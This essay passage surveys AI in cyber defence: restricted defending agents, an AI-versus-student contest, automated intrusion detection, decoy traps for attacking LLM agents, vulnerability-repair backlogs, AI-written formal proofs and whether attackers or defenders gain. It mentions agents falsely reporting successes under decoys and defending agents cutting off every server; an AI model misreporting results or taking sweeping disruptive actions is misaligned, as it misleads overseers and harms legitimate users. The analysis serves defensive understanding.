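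In another experiment, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (*PocketAgents*, 2026) let defending AI agents request only actions from an approved list, and rejected any request in the wrong format. The agents contained an attack modelled on the methods of DarkSide, a criminal extortion group, in 13 of 18 trials. In four trials the system rejected the agent's report as invalid, and in one the agent decided to do nothing. The restrictions lower the risk that an agent will damage the network it protects, but a formatting mistake can leave the intruder free to continue.

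AI agents have also competed against people at defending networks. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes a contest in which ten eight-student teams each defended a network against experts. An eleventh team, entered by Anthropic, consisted of up to 32 AI agents working with little human help. It finished seventh. The comparison is imperfect because the AI team faced its own pair of attackers, who used closely supervised AI agents. Still, the result shows that by May 2026 an AI team could outperform some trained students, though not the best of them.

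Some companies already use AI to detect intruders. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes a Microsoft agent that looks for hidden activity in security incidents at tens of thousands of customers. It raised new alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated. An investigation typically took 28 minutes and cost $2.04. That is fast enough to help during a 15-hour intrusion if something has already triggered an investigation and someone acts on the result.

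The Microsoft agent's precision was 80.1%, based on customer feedback, so about one alert in five was wrong. An analyst can dismiss a false alert in a few minutes, but if a system automatically disconnected a machine after every alert, about one disconnection in five would interrupt legitimate work.

Decoys could help even after an intruder's exploit works. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a defending model use an application's source code to plan traps in advance. Once the system confirms that a visitor is an attacker, it sends all that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The paper cites earlier work in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. Decoys can also lead an agent to report a success that never happened, and a group without skilled hackers might believe the report.

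### The race to repair

Defenders can also remove flaws before anyone attacks. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects. The maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of these reports, and Anthropic knew of 629 repairs:

629 / 5,087 ≈ 12%

Maintainers had had little time to act on recent reports, so the 12% figure doesn't show what share they will eventually fix. Some reports are also wrong or minor, and maintainers may have made repairs that Anthropic had not heard about.

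The backlog is still large. If maintainers made all 629 repairs in the seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they averaged about 90 a month. At that rate, the other 4,458 reports would take around four years to clear, assuming that all of them need repairs and no more arrive. AI tools may speed up repairs, but they will also find more flaws.

AI models find flaws faster than people fix them because a model can search many programs at once, while most of the later steps still need people. Maintainers, for example, have to repair the code without breaking other functions, and many of them may be volunteers with other jobs. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step in its own process, and that it has confirmed many flaws it lacks the capacity to report.

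Writing the repair is probably not the main obstacle. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the AI systems repaired 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, or 80%. But they only had to pass the contest's checks. A maintainer is responsible for the software afterwards, and so is likely to want a person to read each change.

Well-funded projects can fix vulnerabilities much faster. Martin reports that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in October 2026. The 12% figure therefore does not describe software in general, and the shortage of people is probably worst in small projects that many other programs depend on.

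A repair protects only the computers that receive it, and Anthropic warns that a released repair may not be widely installed. An organisation may not know that it uses the affected software, especially if that software is a component of another product. It may also want to test the update first, or wait until it can switch a system off without disrupting its work. Some old equipment no longer receives updates. If maintainers repaired 12% of reported flaws and half of the affected computers received each repair, this would have removed only 6% of the exposure.

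The delay matters because attackers can use flaws that the makers have already repaired. The automated system that Google found in November did this. Zero Energy's machines also had no updates from September 2026 onwards, so AISI's test can't show whether installing updates promptly would have stopped the Astra models.

### Proving that software is safe

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a program never does certain things, so defenders would not have to race to repair the flaws that the proof rules out. An engineer first writes a specification, an exact statement of what must or must not happen. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a separate program checks every step.

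A proof can cover all possible inputs at once, but there are too many to test individually, so testing cannot give the same assurance. A file of only 100 bytes can have 256^100 different contents, or about 10^241. A computer that tried a billion of them every second for a year would cover only about 3 × 10^16.

Until recently, proofs like this took too much expert work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

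The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that automatically tests open-source software. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library. A program checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them. They cover compiled code, the form that a computer runs, so they would also catch a dangerous error introduced in translation from source code.

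The guarantees for the "123 secure libraries" are limited. For example, Anthropic's proofs show that test programs built from a library for the RISC-V family of chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proofs cover test programs that do one thing at a time. Larger inputs, or parts of the library that the test programs never use, could still cause memory errors.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof establishes only that a model of the program meets its specification. If the specification omits a danger, the software can be unsafe even when the proof is correct. They argue that the hard part is now deciding what to prove. Their company sells verification services and so benefits from this difficulty, but the point is hard to dispute.

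Many intrusions also need no software flaw. TechInformed cites figures from the security company Mandiant, whose investigators found in 2024 that exploits were the most common way in, at 33%. Stolen login details accounted for 16% and deceptive messages for 14%. Flawless software would therefore have directly prevented only about a third of those break-ins, and some of the attackers would presumably have found another way in.

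### Whether attackers or defenders gain

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). In August, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations signed an open letter about a "limited window" for strengthening defences, as CBS News reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. Unlike the Five Eyes agencies, several of the signatories sell both the models and the defences, so they would profit if readers followed their advice.

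Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, gives the most specific reasons for expecting attackers to gain more from AI than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his argument. AI tools do well when they get a clear signal of success, and an attacker's agent gets one when an exploit works. A defender's agent often doesn't, because the absence of an intrusion may only mean that nobody tried.

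Chismon also thinks mistakes do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack may have no further consequences, but a bad update or firewall rule can shut down the system it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to consider each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows the defence. The 30-machine experiment supports him on this point, since the defending agents stopped the attacker by cutting off every server.

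His argument is weaker when defenders can work outside live systems. A developer can look for flaws in a copy of a program, test repairs and discard any that fail. A program that checks proofs gives as clear a signal as a working exploit. AISI let several models attack a copy of its systems, and every model found something worth repairing.

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which presents joint work with the NCSC, argues that defenders can keep an advantage as models improve by using AI to strengthen systems, detect intruders and respond faster. Defenders also benefit from being able to read their own code and control their own networks. A single fix can protect everyone who installs it, forcing attackers who relied on that flaw to find another.

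Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* goes further and argues that if AI makes proofs practical enough to use widely, security may no longer depend on repairing flaws before attackers find them. Galois works on formal verification and has an interest in this outcome, but the proofs for 123 libraries are evidence that proofs are becoming easier to produce.

Whether defenders gain in the long run depends partly on how quickly developers create new flaws:

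change in flaws = new flaws − repaired flaws

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and each year its developers repair 300 and introduce 100. The flaws would be gone in five years. If faster, AI-assisted programming raised the number of new flaws to 300 a year, the total would stay at 1,000. Proofs could help by preventing new flaws as well as exposing old ones, but only if developers make them a routine part of their work.

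The warnings are mostly about the next few months or years and the optimism is about what comes later, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Attackers can use a new model as soon as they get it, while defenders need time to repair and update their systems. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a statement from November 2026, warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and partly blames organisations that bought "tech on the cheap". Few of those organisations are likely to replace all of that technology within two years.

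A violent group that could not hack before would gain from a capable AI agent even if defenders gained more. According to Computer Weekly, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, worries most for now about "the growing accessibility of potent cyber capabilities to new actors". But such a group would face the same defences as other attackers, and a well-monitored organisation that keeps its systems up to date would be much harder to attack than any simulated network on which an agent has so far succeeded.
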